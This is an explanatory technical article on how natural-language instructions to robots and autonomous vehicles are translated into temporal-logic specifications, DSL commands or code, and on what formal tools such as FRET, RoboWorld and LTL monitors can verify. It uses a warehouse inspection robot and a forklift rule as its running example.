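# Language-based control layers for autonomous systems: what can be verified, what can be audited and what is guaranteed

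## From an instruction to a movement: the background

A language-based control layer is software that sits between an instruction in words and a machine's actuators (its motors, brakes and grippers). The layer interprets the instruction, or checks or restricts the machine's proposed behaviour. The machine may be a warehouse robot, a car, a drone, or a software agent that acts through other programs. Many layers rely on a *specification*, a precise statement of which behaviours the machine may or must show, usually written as a logical formula.

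Computer scientists have used temporal logic, which describes sequences of events, to reason about programs since the late 1970s, and roboticists later adopted it to specify what a robot should do. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) mentions LTLMoP, a toolkit from 2010 that lets people give a robot its goals in structured English, as one of the easier ways to write such specifications. Large language models have since made this accessible to more people, because they accept ordinary sentences from users who don't know temporal logic.

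Several industries were trying out such machines in 2026. On 4 June Amazon introduced a new version of Proteus, its robot for moving carts of nearly 400 kg, that workers can direct in plain language. A worker says what needs doing, and the robot works out the priority, route and timing. According to The Robot Report's *Proteus gets natural-language ability as Amazon expands European robot deployments* (2026), the existing version was in use at 24 US fulfilment centres, while the new one was still being tested in Amazon's laboratories, with a European launch planned for the first half of 2027.

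The US military wants the same thing for whole fleets. In January its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology, opened a $100 million prize challenge for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", a layer that turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into commands that machines carry out. In DIU's announcement (2026), the general in charge of the military's autonomous warfare group asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", and added that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the goal is for one service member without special training to give broad commands to a group of vehicles at once. The programme had advanced by 19 November, but the Pentagon was withholding the results until the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances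 Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

Industrial inspection is a more modest case. In April, Boston Dynamics added a Google DeepMind model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, to the software that analyses pictures from its four-legged robot Spot. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics integrates Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics model into Spot inspection platform* (2026) gives examples of questions the system can answer, such as whether someone left a door open or spilled something on the floor.

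### Four stages between the words and the wheels

The example from here on is a wheeled inspection robot in a warehouse that is given this order: "Inspect the pump in the loading bay, then return to the dock. Never enter the bay while a forklift is in it."

The software first has to interpret the instruction by working out which pump the speaker means, where the bay begins, and what sensor reading counts as a forklift being in it. Roboticists call this linking of words to objects, readings and actions *grounding*.

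A planner then looks for a sequence of actions. In the classical scheme, which *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes at length, every action has preconditions and effects. For example, the robot must be at the entrance before it can enter the bay, and the effect of entering is that the robot is inside. The planner chains actions so that the effects of each one satisfy the preconditions of the next: drive to the entrance, enter, drive to the pump, take the readings, leave, dock.

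Each action runs as a *skill*, a behaviour with feedback that lasts for many control steps. A skill has conditions for starting, a policy that picks the movements, and a rule for stopping. Quartey points out that a skill may stop because it succeeded, ran out of time or failed, so stopping alone doesn't show that it worked. Low-level control turns the skill's output into wheel speeds and motor currents many times a second. Information also travels back up to the planner, which has to find another sequence of actions if, for example, no collision-free path to the pump exists.

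Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a demonstration that shows these stages in a real robot. The company's engineers connected an earlier Gemini Robotics model to Spot and gave it a few "tools", small scripts that translate the model's requests into calls to Spot's programming interface. The tools covered moving between locations, taking pictures, identifying objects, grasping them and putting them down. When told to make sure that the shoes by the front door were on the rack, the model requested an image, identified the shoes and called the pickup tool. Spot's existing software did the walking and grasping. Each tool returned a result or an error message, for instance that the robot cannot pick something up while its hand is full, and the model adjusted. The engineers call the work experimental. They also found that "take a picture" was not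 a detailed enough description of a tool, and had to explain in prose that the front cameras sit too low to show what is on a raised surface.

In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) sent a drone and ground robots on seven different missions stated in natural language, over distances of up to a kilometre. A language model on the ground robot's side infers which kinds of object matter to the mission and directs the drone to look for them. The drone sends back a graph of places and objects, in which a link between two places means that the path between them is free of obstacles. The planner works from this graph, so all its conclusions depend on the graph being right. In these trials, the team assumed that the ground robots could drive on whatever the drone's vision software labelled as road.

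### Where a control layer can sit

A layer can act before planning. It translates a rule such as "never enter the bay while a forklift is in it" into a formula, and the planner can then search only among sequences that satisfy it. The layer can also reject an order outright.

It can also sit between the plan and its execution, where it checks the finished plan and rejects any that enters the bay without first looking for a forklift. Spot's tool list also works at this point, and the engineers argue that it keeps the robot predictable because the model cannot invent capabilities that the interface lacks. The list limits which actions the robot can take but has no rule about when they are acceptable, so a "go to" tool would drive the inspection robot into a bay whether or not it was occupied, unless somebody had written the forklift check into the script.

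The last position for a control layer is around the actuators. A *monitor* reports when the running system breaks the specification or is about to. A *shield* also replaces the unsafe action with a permitted one, such as braking at the threshold. A layer here can use current sensor readings, which a plan made earlier could not take into account, but it usually has much less information about what the person wanted.

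Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps. They distinguish safety measures at planning time, at policy time (while a model is generating its proposed actions) and at execution time. They warn that evidence from one stage does not carry over to another. For example, formally verifying a plan does not show that the robot will touch things safely.

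### Models that skip the middle

All of this assumes there is something between the words and the motion for a layer to inspect. A *vision-language-action model*, a neural network trained on robot experience as well as text and images, does not necessarily provide it. The model takes in camera pictures and an instruction and outputs movements. The Polish company Nomagic already runs one in live warehouses. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reports the company's figure that the model halved the number of times a robot's own mistake forced a human to step in.

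When such a model controls the inspection robot, it takes in the word "never" and outputs wheel commands. The network may well represent the forklift and the prohibition internally, but it produces no formula that a person could read and no plan that a program could reject. Only the robot's behaviour remains open to inspection, so engineers can count failures over many runs or put a shield around the actuators. *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, 2025) compares more than 20 such models and lists formal verification among the open problems.

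Language models can direct a robot at several levels, which makes the choice less stark. Cladera and colleagues list planners whose language model outputs navigation goals, statements in a formal planning language, program code or calls to learned behaviours. What there is to check depends on the type of output. A learned policy can also serve as a single skill inside a layered system. Quartey trained skills that output both movements and a running prediction of their effects ("the robot is holding the block"), which a planner can use to notice that a step has gone wrong. The same network produces the movements and the prediction, and Quartey does not treat the prediction as an independent measurement.

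### Writing the order as a formula

To check anything, the layer needs statements that are plainly true or false at each moment. Logicians call these *atomic propositions*. The example needs four:

- *pump*: the robot is inspecting the pump
- *dock*: the robot is at the dock
- *bay*: the robot is in the loading bay
- *forklift*: a forklift is in the loading bay

A *trace* is a sequence of steps, each listing the propositions that hold at that step. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for making statements about traces. It adds four operators to the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then). G *p* means that *p* holds at every step from now on, F *p* that it holds now or at some later step, and X *p* that it holds at the next step. *p* U *q* means that *q* holds now or at some later step and that *p* holds at every step until then. The order of the symbols matters. G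 ¬bay means that the robot is never in the bay from now on, whereas ¬G bay means only that it is outside the bay at some step.

The task becomes

F(pump ∧ F dock)

which reads: at some step the robot inspects the pump, and at that step or a later one it is at the dock. The prohibition becomes

G((forklift ∧ ¬bay) → X ¬bay)

or: at every step, if a forklift is in the bay and the robot is outside, the robot is still outside at the next step. This is one reading of an English sentence that allows others, since it lets a robot that is already inside stay there when a forklift arrives.

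Here are two runs of the robot. After the last step, it stays at the dock for ever in both.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock | dock |
| 1 | forklift | forklift |
| 2 | (none) | forklift, bay |
| 3 | bay | forklift, bay, pump |
| 4 | bay, pump | forklift |
| 5 | (none) | dock |
| 6 | dock | dock |

In run A the robot leaves the dock and finds a forklift in the bay at step 1. The prohibition requires the robot to be outside the bay at step 2, and it is. By then the forklift has gone, so the robot may enter at step 3. It inspects the pump at step 4 and is back at the dock at step 6. Run A satisfies both formulas.

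Run B starts the same way, but at step 2 the robot is in the bay when the prohibition required it to be outside. Steps 1 and 2 alone break the rule for the whole trace, whatever happens afterwards. The task formula still holds, because the robot is at the pump at step 3 and at the dock at step 5. Anyone who scored the robot only on finished jobs would count run B as a success, and a quicker one than run A.

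How the software divides time into steps also affects which violations it can detect. Tumova and colleagues describe two common ways: start a new step whenever a proposition changes, or sample at a fixed interval. Suppose the robot samples once a second, and within one second a forklift drives into the empty bay and the robot follows. The trace goes from an empty step straight to one with both *forklift* and *bay*. There was no forklift at the earlier step, so the trace satisfies the formula even though the robot did what the order forbids.

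### Automata, and the difference between "never" and "eventually"

A program can check such a formula by turning it into an *automaton*, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them as it reads a trace one step at a time. Quartey draws the automaton for F(k ∧ F f), a formula about a kitchen and a fridge that has the same shape as the pump task. For the pump task, the three states are waiting for the pump, waiting for the dock, and done. Being at the dock at step 0 changes nothing, because the automaton is still waiting for the pump. In run A, it moves to the second state at step 4 and to the third at step 6.

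The automaton for the prohibition also needs three states. It starts in "free" and moves to "barred" at a step where a forklift is in the bay and the robot is outside. If the robot is in the bay at the next step, the automaton moves to "violated", which it can never leave. If the robot is still outside, the automaton stays in "barred" while the forklift is in the bay and returns to "free" once the forklift has gone. Run B reaches "violated" at step 2.

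The two automata differ in what a finite recording can prove or refute. The prohibition is a *safety property*, which requires that something never happens. A robot can satisfy it by never leaving its dock. A single violation refutes it, but no recording, however long, proves that the robot will always obey it. The task is a *liveness property*, which requires that something eventually happens. A recording can show that the robot has completed the task, but no finite recording can refute it, because the robot could still inspect the pump later. Synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers, addresses whether any controller can satisfy both formulas when a forklift may park in the bay indefinitely.

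"Safety" here is a technical term for the form of a statement, so "The robot never plays music" is also a safety property. Kim and colleagues use the word in its everyday sense of preventing harm to people and objects, and also for avoiding states the robot cannot recover from.

Real orders tend to come with deadlines and limits, but LTL does not measure elapsed time. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) replaces the yes-or-no propositions with thresholds on measured quantities and attaches time intervals to the operators. If *pump* and *dock* now mean that the robot's measured distance from each is below some limit, then F<sub>[0,300]</sub>(pump ∧ F<sub>[0,300]</sub> dock) gives the robot five minutes to reach the pump and five more to get back. A recording of at most ten minutes is enough to determine whether it did so.

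STL also has a measure of how well a run satisfies a formula, called *robustness*. For G<sub>[0,600]</sub>(speed ≤ 2 m/s), it is the smallest value that 2 minus the speed takes over the ten minutes. A run that peaks at 1.7 m/s scores 0.3, and one that peaks at 2.4 m/s scores −0.4. The score shows an engineer how close the robot came to the limit, which a result of "satisfied" alone would not. STL's extra expressiveness also makes verification and synthesis harder. Tumova and colleagues note that both are generally decidable for LTL, meaning that some procedure always ends with an answer, but generally not for STL.

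### Meeting the specification and having the right one

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification describes what people want. Suppose the warehouse manager had meant that the robot must leave the bay as soon as a forklift drives in. A robot that stays beside the pump would pass verification against the formula above but would not do what the manager wanted. Quartey similarly notes that a plan can satisfy a specification that misrepresents the instruction.

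Verification is also limited because it usually works on a model of the robot and its surroundings. *Model checking*, for instance, tests every behaviour of the model against the formula and returns a counterexample if one fails. Kim and colleagues class such results as formal evidence, valid only within the stated assumptions. They distinguish it from statistical evidence, which bounds the chance of failure under its own assumptions, and from empirical evidence, which records what happened in the situations tested.

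Three questions need separate answers for any control layer: whether people can read the rule, whether behaviour can be checked against it, and whether the check holds in the world. In the example, reading the rule means that the manager looks at G((forklift ∧ ¬bay) → X ¬bay), or a friendlier rendering of it, and notices that it lets a robot already in the bay stay there. The automaton can check behaviour against the rule if it is given a plan, a model or a trace. But the check may not hold in the world. If the robot's camera misses a forklift behind a stack of pallets, the trace shows an empty bay, so the check passes even though the robot drives in while the forklift is there.

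## Natural, controlled and domain-specific instruction languages

Most instruction languages for machines are compromises between the precision of formal logic and the ease of writing ordinary English. Few warehouse managers could write the formula G((forklift ∧ ¬bay) → X ¬bay), which has exactly one meaning. They could easily write "Never enter the bay while a forklift is in it", but that sentence leaves open what a robot already in the bay should do.

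*Free natural language* is whatever the user says. A *controlled natural language* looks like English but has a fixed grammar and vocabulary, so that each sentence has one defined meaning. A *domain-specific language* (DSL) is a small formal language for one kind of task, such as giving driving commands. A language model can also turn an instruction directly into *general-purpose code*, such as Python, which the machine then runs.

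| Language | Who can write it | Does each sentence have one meaning? | What software can check | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free natural language | Anyone | No | Very little before translation | Almost nothing |
| Controlled natural language | People who have learned its grammar | Yes, once its terms have definitions | Conflicts between rules; plans, models and traces against a rule | Anything its grammar has no form for |
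| DSL | Engineers, or a language model on a user's behalf | Yes: whatever the software that executes it does | Whether a command is permitted and its values are within limits | Anything its designers left out |
| General-purpose code | Programmers, or a language model on a user's behalf | Yes, though it may be hard to work out | Grammar, types and test results; deeper properties only case by case | Nothing that a computer can do |

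### Free language, and a catalogue of common orders

Even short orders can be ambiguous. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office", which may or may not mean the kitchen first. If it does, an expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. To rule that out, the expert has to add (¬office) U kitchen, which keeps the robot out of the office until it has reached the kitchen. The team collected 441 natural-language requirements, nearly all from tools that robot developers use, and found most of them ambiguous.

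Their remedy is a catalogue of 22 *specification patterns*, which they derived from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. Each pattern pairs a common kind of order with a template formula and with example traces. Three of them look like candidates for "Inspect the pump, then return to the dock":

- *visit*: F pump ∧ F dock
- *sequenced visit*: F(pump ∧ F dock)
- *ordered visit*: F(pump ∧ F dock) ∧ ((¬dock) U pump)

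The inspection robot starts at its dock, so F dock is already true at step 0, and the robot could satisfy the first formula by inspecting the pump and staying there. No run can satisfy the third formula, which forbids the robot to be at the dock before it has reached the pump, even though it sounds closest to the word "then". Only the second formula expresses the instruction correctly. The catalogue makes the choice between these formulas explicit, but a person still has to select the right one.

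Menghi and colleagues could produce 1,154 of 1,251 existing formal specifications (92%) from their patterns. Those specifications came from research papers and two development environments, one of them LTLMoP, so the figure covers what engineers had already formalized and doesn't show how much of what warehouse workers say would fit. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes a translator that draws on the same catalogue. It reports four reference formulas that the translator's selection of patterns could not express, such as a ban on a certain location and a certain bottle occurring together. The system leaves such formulas to a second translator that does not depend on patterns.

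### FRET, field by field

Controlled languages are an old idea. One survey covers 100 of them based on English, going back to 1930. A current one for engineers is FRETISH, the language of the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), open-source software from NASA's Ames Research Center. In FRETISH, with "&" for "and" and "!" for "not", the running example's prohibition is:

**Whenever forklift & !bay Robot shall at the next timepoint satisfy !bay**

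A FRETISH sentence has up to five main fields, plus the compulsory word "shall":

- *Scope* is the part of the run in which the rule applies. The example has none, so the rule covers the whole run. With "in inspection mode" at the front, the ban would lapse as soon as the robot switched to another mode. Other options include "before", "after" and "only in" a mode.
- *Condition* is what sets off the obligation: here, a forklift in the bay and the robot outside it.
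- *Component* is the part of the system that has to comply. It helps engineers to divide up the work but has no effect on the formula.
- *Timing* fixes when the response must hold, relative to the condition. There are ten options, among them "immediately", "always", "within 30 seconds" and "until" some event.
- *Response* is what must then be true: the robot is outside the bay.

Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe how FRET assembles a formula from these fields. It starts with the timing and response, which give X ¬bay. A scope would confine this to certain intervals, but here there is none. The word "whenever" then puts the result inside G(condition → …), which yields

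G((forklift ∧ ¬bay) → X ¬bay)

and this is the formula from the previous section.

The exact words matter more than an English speaker would expect. In FRETISH, "if", "when" and "upon" set off the obligation only at the moment when the condition *becomes* true. If *c* stands for forklift ∧ ¬bay, replacing "whenever" with "if" gives

G((¬c ∧ X c) → X X ¬bay) ∧ (c → X ¬bay)

Suppose a forklift arrives at step 1, and the robot waits outside at step 2 but drives in at step 3 while the forklift is still there. The "whenever" rule forbids this, but the "if" rule permits it because the condition became true only once, at step 1, and the robot was outside one step later. Run B in the previous section, where the robot enters at step 2, breaks both rules, so an engineer who tested only that run would not notice the difference.

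A wrong or missing entry in the timing field can also make the rule exclude nothing. With "immediately" instead of "at the next timepoint", the formula becomes G((forklift ∧ ¬bay) → ¬bay), which every possible run satisfies because the condition already includes ¬bay. If the field is left empty, FRET assumes "eventually", and every run again satisfies the rule.

NASA's FRET tutorial slides translate the English requirement "The altitude hold autopilot shall maintain altitude whenever altitude hold is selected" as "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude". In FRET, "always" applies from the trigger to the end of the scope, which here is the end of the flight. A pilot who switched altitude hold off to land would therefore cause a violation. "Whenever … immediately" would match the English, but FRET had no such form of "whenever" until Mavridou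 and colleagues added it.

They also added an optional sixth field for probability, as in "with probability ≥ 0.9", and put it directly before the timing. If it stood at the start of the sentence, it would apply to the rule as a whole. A rule whose condition rarely arose could then meet its probability threshold even if the response failed every time.

### Where the meaning comes from

A translation into logic gives every sentence a formula, but showing that the formula is correct requires a separate definition of what the sentence means. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) defines that meaning as the set of all traces that obey the sentence. The scope picks out intervals of a trace. Within each interval, the condition picks out the steps that trigger the obligation, and the timing determines where the response must hold after each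 trigger. If nothing triggers the obligation, the trace obeys the sentence trivially.

They then used a theorem prover to prove that a trace belongs to this set exactly when it satisfies the formula that FRET generates. The proof covers the 160 combinations of scope, condition and timing that existed at the time, for formulas that look back from the latest step, which suit monitors. The language has since grown to 560 combinations, and Mavridou and colleagues rely on testing for the new ones. They generate random models, work out the expected answer separately, and compare it with what a model checker computes from the formula. They describe the method as systematic but not exhaustive. The forklift sentence uses the new "whenever", so its translation is supported by the tests rather than the proof.

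Once rules have a formal meaning, software can compare them before anyone builds the machine. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, rewrote 146 safety requirements for a robot that helps people dress. One rule required the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk. Two others required it to use several input channels before confirming if speech was incomplete or background noise was too loud. FRET reported a conflict because the first rule can force a confirmation before the robot has used those channels. The automatic check ran out of time on several groups of rules and crashed on one.

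FRETISH also has gaps. The response has no place for an open-ended "and after that", so F(pump ∧ F dock) does not fit into a single sentence. The author can write "Robot shall eventually satisfy pump" and "Whenever pump Robot shall eventually satisfy dock", but together these require a return to the dock after every visit to the pump, which is a little more than the original requires. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) report that they had no way to say "every" or "some", so for an aircraft engine controller they had to imitate "all sensors" with a naming convention. They also found changes between modes awkward to describe. For a lung ventilator, they put 121 of 142 requirements into FRETISH, and some of the others could not be expressed in it.

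### RoboWorld: writing down what the surroundings may do

Rules for a robot usually depend on assumptions about its surroundings, such as the temperature, wind or layout of rooms, but Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) note in *RoboWorld* that roboticists rarely record these precisely. Missing assumptions can undermine verification in two ways. Tests generated from a model without them may include situations that can never occur. A property such as collision avoidance may also hold only if no obstacle is right in front of the robot when it sets off, because even a well-programmed robot may hit one that close.

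RoboWorld is a controlled natural language for these assumptions. Its documents describe the robot's working area and physical platform. Software converts each document into an intermediate form and then into a *process algebra*, a mathematical notation for systems that run side by side and interact. The algebra used here also handles continuous quantities such as position and speed. The resulting model deliberately covers every environment that meets the assumptions because, its developers argue, nobody can build a complete model of an environment unless it is very simple.

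For the warehouse, the engineers might assume that forklifts stop at the threshold before they enter the bay. They could then discard any test in which a forklift comes in at full speed. But a proof that used this assumption would not apply to a warehouse where drivers ignore the threshold. Stating the assumption in readable English matters because the warehouse staff are the people who know whether drivers stop, and few of them can read process algebra.

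Baxter and colleagues gave two reasons for using a fixed grammar instead of statistical language processing. There were no large collections of such assumptions to train on, and a fixed grammar lets software derive a formal meaning automatically. Language models that accept ordinary prose have weakened the first reason since 2023, but the second still holds.

### A command language for a self-driving car

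FRETISH and RoboWorld are for engineers who sit down to write a document. A passenger who wants the car to slow down needs something quicker. Seegert, Moller and Betz (2026), in *Modular Autonomy with Conversational Interaction*, built a DSL for Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. The passenger speaks freely, a language model translates the request into a DSL command, and ordinary software checks and executes the command. The DSL has five categories of command:

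- *Information*: "When do we arrive at the destination?"
- *Mission control*: "Start driving autonomously."
- *Configuration*, for lasting preferences: "Keep more distance to the car in front."
- *Cooperation*, for single manoeuvres: "Turn right when it's possible."
- *Intervention*, for correcting the car's mistakes: "The traffic light is green."

A command consists of a category, an action and, where necessary, named values. To limit the speed to 90 km/h, the language model outputs the category CONFIG, the action SET_PARAM, the name max_vel and the value 90.0. Engineers have defined what each action does by linking it by hand to a particular message or setting in Autoware, in a program called the validation and interface node. The node refuses any action without such a link, including any the model invents, and any value outside its limits. Autoware also applies its own safety checks to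 manoeuvres such as lane changes.

The system calls the language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, twice. The first call turns the recorded speech into a command. The node tries to execute the command, and Autoware reports whether it succeeded. The second call uses that result to write the reply to the passenger, who therefore hears "I am turning left" only after Autoware has accepted the turn.

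The team tested the translation on 200 instructions they had written themselves and converted to synthetic speech. The model produced the correct command for 194 of them (97%). Accuracy fell to 73% when the prompt contained no examples. The whole system then drove a simulated route 30 times, with a request from each category, and completed 29 runs. The other run failed because of a server error. An earlier Autoware interface with a different DSL reached 87%. Seegert and colleagues suggest that theirs did better because its commands are based on what passengers want rather than on the software's modules. But the two teams used different instructions and models, so the comparison cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

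The six mistranslations show the limits of validation. In one, the model confused sideways acceleration with forward acceleration. Such a command is well formed, and a check of actions and values would not stop it as long as the number is within its limits. The sentence "The traffic light is green" is more worrying because, on the simulated route, it made the car drive through a light that its software had registered as red. The node can check that the override is a permitted action, but not that the light is green. The delay also matters, since "Emergency, stop now" is one of the example requests. Translation took a median of 1.67 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 23 metres.

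The command format has no "while" or "until", so a passenger could not state the forklift rule unless the engineers first added a special action. Other DSLs are built around rules instead of commands, including enforcement languages such as AgentSpec, which restrict a software agent as it runs.

### Why general-purpose code is the hardest to verify

A language model with access to the inspection robot's programming interface might respond to the order with something like this:

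```
while not at(pump):
    if not forklift_in(bay):
        step_towards(pump)
```

The code is short and seems to comply with the prohibition. To confirm that it does, a reviewer would have to know how far the robot moves in one call of step_towards, whether a forklift can drive in during the call, and what happens if the camera fails. The loop also never ends if a forklift parks in the bay.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether it will ever drive the robot into the bay. Suppose one could. Given any program P that does no driving, we could add a last line that drives the robot into the bay. The longer program would reach that line exactly if P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs, so the checker cannot exist. Henry Gordon Rice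 generalized the result in 1953 to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Computer scientists call such properties *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Although a particular program can still be proved safe, the theorem means that a tool for arbitrary code must sometimes fail to reach an answer, raise false alarms, miss errors or need human help. For example, to verify the Python software of an arm that grasps spent rocket stages, Farrell and colleagues modelled the code by hand in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and added statements about what each loop leaves unchanged. Such a proof applies to the Python program only as far as the model matches it, so the team also ran monitors in simulation and on the physical arm. The monitors uncovered errors in the requirements.

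One of that software's routines, which thins out a three-dimensional image, became a challenge at VerifyThis 2022, a program verification competition. The best three teams completed two of the five tasks, concentrating on showing that the routine uses memory safely and finishes. Nobody proved that its output was a correct, thinner version of the input. The result gives an idea of how much work it takes to verify a single routine, though it dates from 2022 and doesn't establish a limit on what provers can do.

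Restricting the language makes some of these questions answerable. An Autoware command contains no loops, so the node can check it by looking it up. Checking an LTL formula against a finite model is also decidable. *Portable High-level Agent Programming with golog++* (Mataré, Viehmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a robot language that allows loops but gives every expression a fixed type. If a program tries to put a block somewhere that is not on the list of locations, the programmer sees an error before the robot moves. Types catch common mistakes like this, but they don't catch a robot entering a correctly named bay at the wrong time. The programmer can also limit how many actions the planner looks ahead, so that planning stops even if the program has a loop that might not.

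Restricted languages do not let people say everything they want to. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues evaluated QUARTET, a later pattern language for missions with quantities such as probabilities and costs. It could express over 95% of the quantitative requirements in a selection of research papers. Software could translate only 75% of these, or roughly seven in ten of the whole selection, into a logic that a model checker accepts. The other requirements that QUARTET could express can be stated precisely but not checked automatically.

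### Does a restricted language only move the ambiguity?

A sceptic could still object that the hard part has been moved into the definitions of the terms. FRET treats "forklift" as a label that is true or false, and does not define whether it covers a pallet truck, or a forklift with only its prongs over the threshold. One rule for the dressing robot reads "Robot shall before dressing_complete satisfy correct_dressing_performed". The order of the two events is clear, but almost everything a patient would care about depends on how "correct_dressing_performed" is defined.

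Chakraborty and colleagues found losses of this kind. One of their original requirements required the robot to listen for speech while it was giving audio feedback, and another required it to stop the feedback when the user spoke. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which covered only stopping the feedback, so the requirement to listen was lost. The requirements also used the words "valid", "accurate", "correct" and "safe" in related but different senses, and FRET has no way to record how they depend on one another.

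Ambiguity in a label is easier to deal with than ambiguity spread through a text, because engineers can list the labels and define each one once for every rule that uses it. FRETISH's fixed grammar also removes ambiguity outside the labels. One requirement was that the robot track the user, give a warning at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. FRETISH has no "and/or", so the team had to work out what the robot should do in each situation, and wrote three separate rules. The team also replaced "in a timely manner" with 30 seconds in one rule and five time steps in another, and "a high level of accuracy" with a probability of at least 0.9.

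On this evidence, the reply is largely right about grammar, although a fixed grammar can introduce new misunderstandings, as the difference between "if" and "whenever" shows. Experiments are needed to find out whether readers notice them. The reply is right about labels and numbers only if someone who knows the correct ones is available to supply them. FRET can show that "timely" needs a number but cannot determine that number. The 30 seconds came from an expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory and spent about ten hours helping the team clarify such points. A language model that writes the FRETISH sentence can fill in 30 seconds itself, in which case the team may never consult the expert.

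## Translating instructions into logic, and how often the translation is right

A language model that turns free English into a formula has to decide points that the speaker may never have considered. "Never enter the bay while a forklift is in it" has at least two readings. The formula in the previous sections is an *entry ban*:

G((forklift ∧ ¬bay) → X ¬bay)

A translator could just as well produce a *presence ban*:

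G(forklift → ¬bay)

This means the robot is never in the bay at the same time as a forklift. Each formula permits something the other forbids, even though this one sounds stricter. Here are two more runs. After the last step of each, the robot stays at the dock and no forklift returns.

| Step | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock | dock |
| 1 | bay | forklift |
| 2 | forklift, bay | bay |
| 3 | dock | dock |

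In run C, a forklift drives into the bay while the robot is already inside, which breaks the presence ban but not the entry ban. In run D, the forklift leaves and the robot enters within the same step. The two are never in the bay together, so the presence ban holds, but the run breaks the entry ban, which required the robot to be outside at step 2. Runs A and B from the first section do not distinguish the two bans, because run A satisfies both and run B breaks both.

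Under the presence ban, a forklift driver can put the robot in breach at any moment by driving in, and the robot cannot prevent this. A manager who wants the robot to leave promptly probably means another formula, G(forklift → X ¬bay), which gives the robot one step to get out.

### What counts as a correct translation

Two formulas are *logically equivalent* if exactly the same traces satisfy both. For example, G ¬bay and ¬F bay are equivalent. Researchers count a translation as correct if it is equivalent to the formula the speaker intended. For LTL, software can always check this by searching for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. For the two bans, it would find a trace like run C.

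Software cannot find out what the speaker intended, so researchers write a *reference formula* for each test instruction and treat it as the intention. An accuracy figure therefore measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference formulas, and their reading can be debatable. One instruction in *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tells a robot to keep out of a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the delivery can happen at any time, or that it must come after the robot reaches the street. The reference formula allows delivery at any time, so a translator that picks the other reading gets no credit, even though many readers might agree with it.

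### Lifting, translating and linking

Many translators split the job into three steps, which *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) defines. *Lifting* replaces the phrases that describe states or actions with numbered placeholders. The forklift order becomes "Never prop_1 while prop_2", where prop_1 stands for "enter the bay" and prop_2 for "a forklift is in it". *Translation*, in a narrow sense, turns the lifted sentence into a formula such as G(prop_2 → ¬prop_1). *Linking* then attaches each placeholder to a symbol that the system defines. *GinSign* calls this step grounding, but it does not connect the symbol to the sensors behind it.

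For the forklift order, the same lifted formula can produce either ban, depending on which symbol is linked to prop_1. If the only symbol available is *bay*, the result is the presence ban. If the engineers have defined *entering* as being outside now and inside at the next step (¬bay ∧ X bay), linking prop_1 to it gives G(forklift → ¬(¬bay ∧ X bay)), which simplifies to the entry ban.

Lifting can also go wrong. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same University of Florida group, reports that a chat model asked to rewrite a sentence with placeholders sometimes drops a word such as "eventually", which changes the formula. The group's system, GraFT, instead uses a smaller model, BERT, to label each word with a number, leaving the sentence unchanged. A word outside any proposition gets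 0, and words that refer to the same thing share a number. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", the word "it" gets the same number as "asset". On long inputs with 11 to 15 propositions, BERT lifted at least 95% correctly and GPT-4, now an old model, about 70%.

GinSign concentrates on linking. It starts from the system's *signature*, a list of types (such as Item and Location), predicates (such as *deliver*, which takes an item and a location) and constants (such as *backpack* and *loading_dock*). For the order "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping", lifting and translation give F(prop_1 ∧ F prop_2). GinSign must then map prop_1 to search(backpack) and prop_2 to deliver(backpack, loading_dock), although the signature contains neither "bookbag" nor "shipping".

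GinSign selects the predicate first, then its arguments. The warehouse signature used in the tests has five predicates, 80 items and two locations, which combine into 322 possible propositions. If GinSign selects *deliver*, which takes exactly one item and one location, it then selects from the 80 items and finally from the two locations. For each selection, BERT takes the phrase and a list of candidates as input and points to one candidate. If the list has more than 20 entries, BERT selects a winner from each batch of 20 and then selects among the winners. Since the candidates are part of the input, engineers can give the same classifier a different system's list without changing its design.

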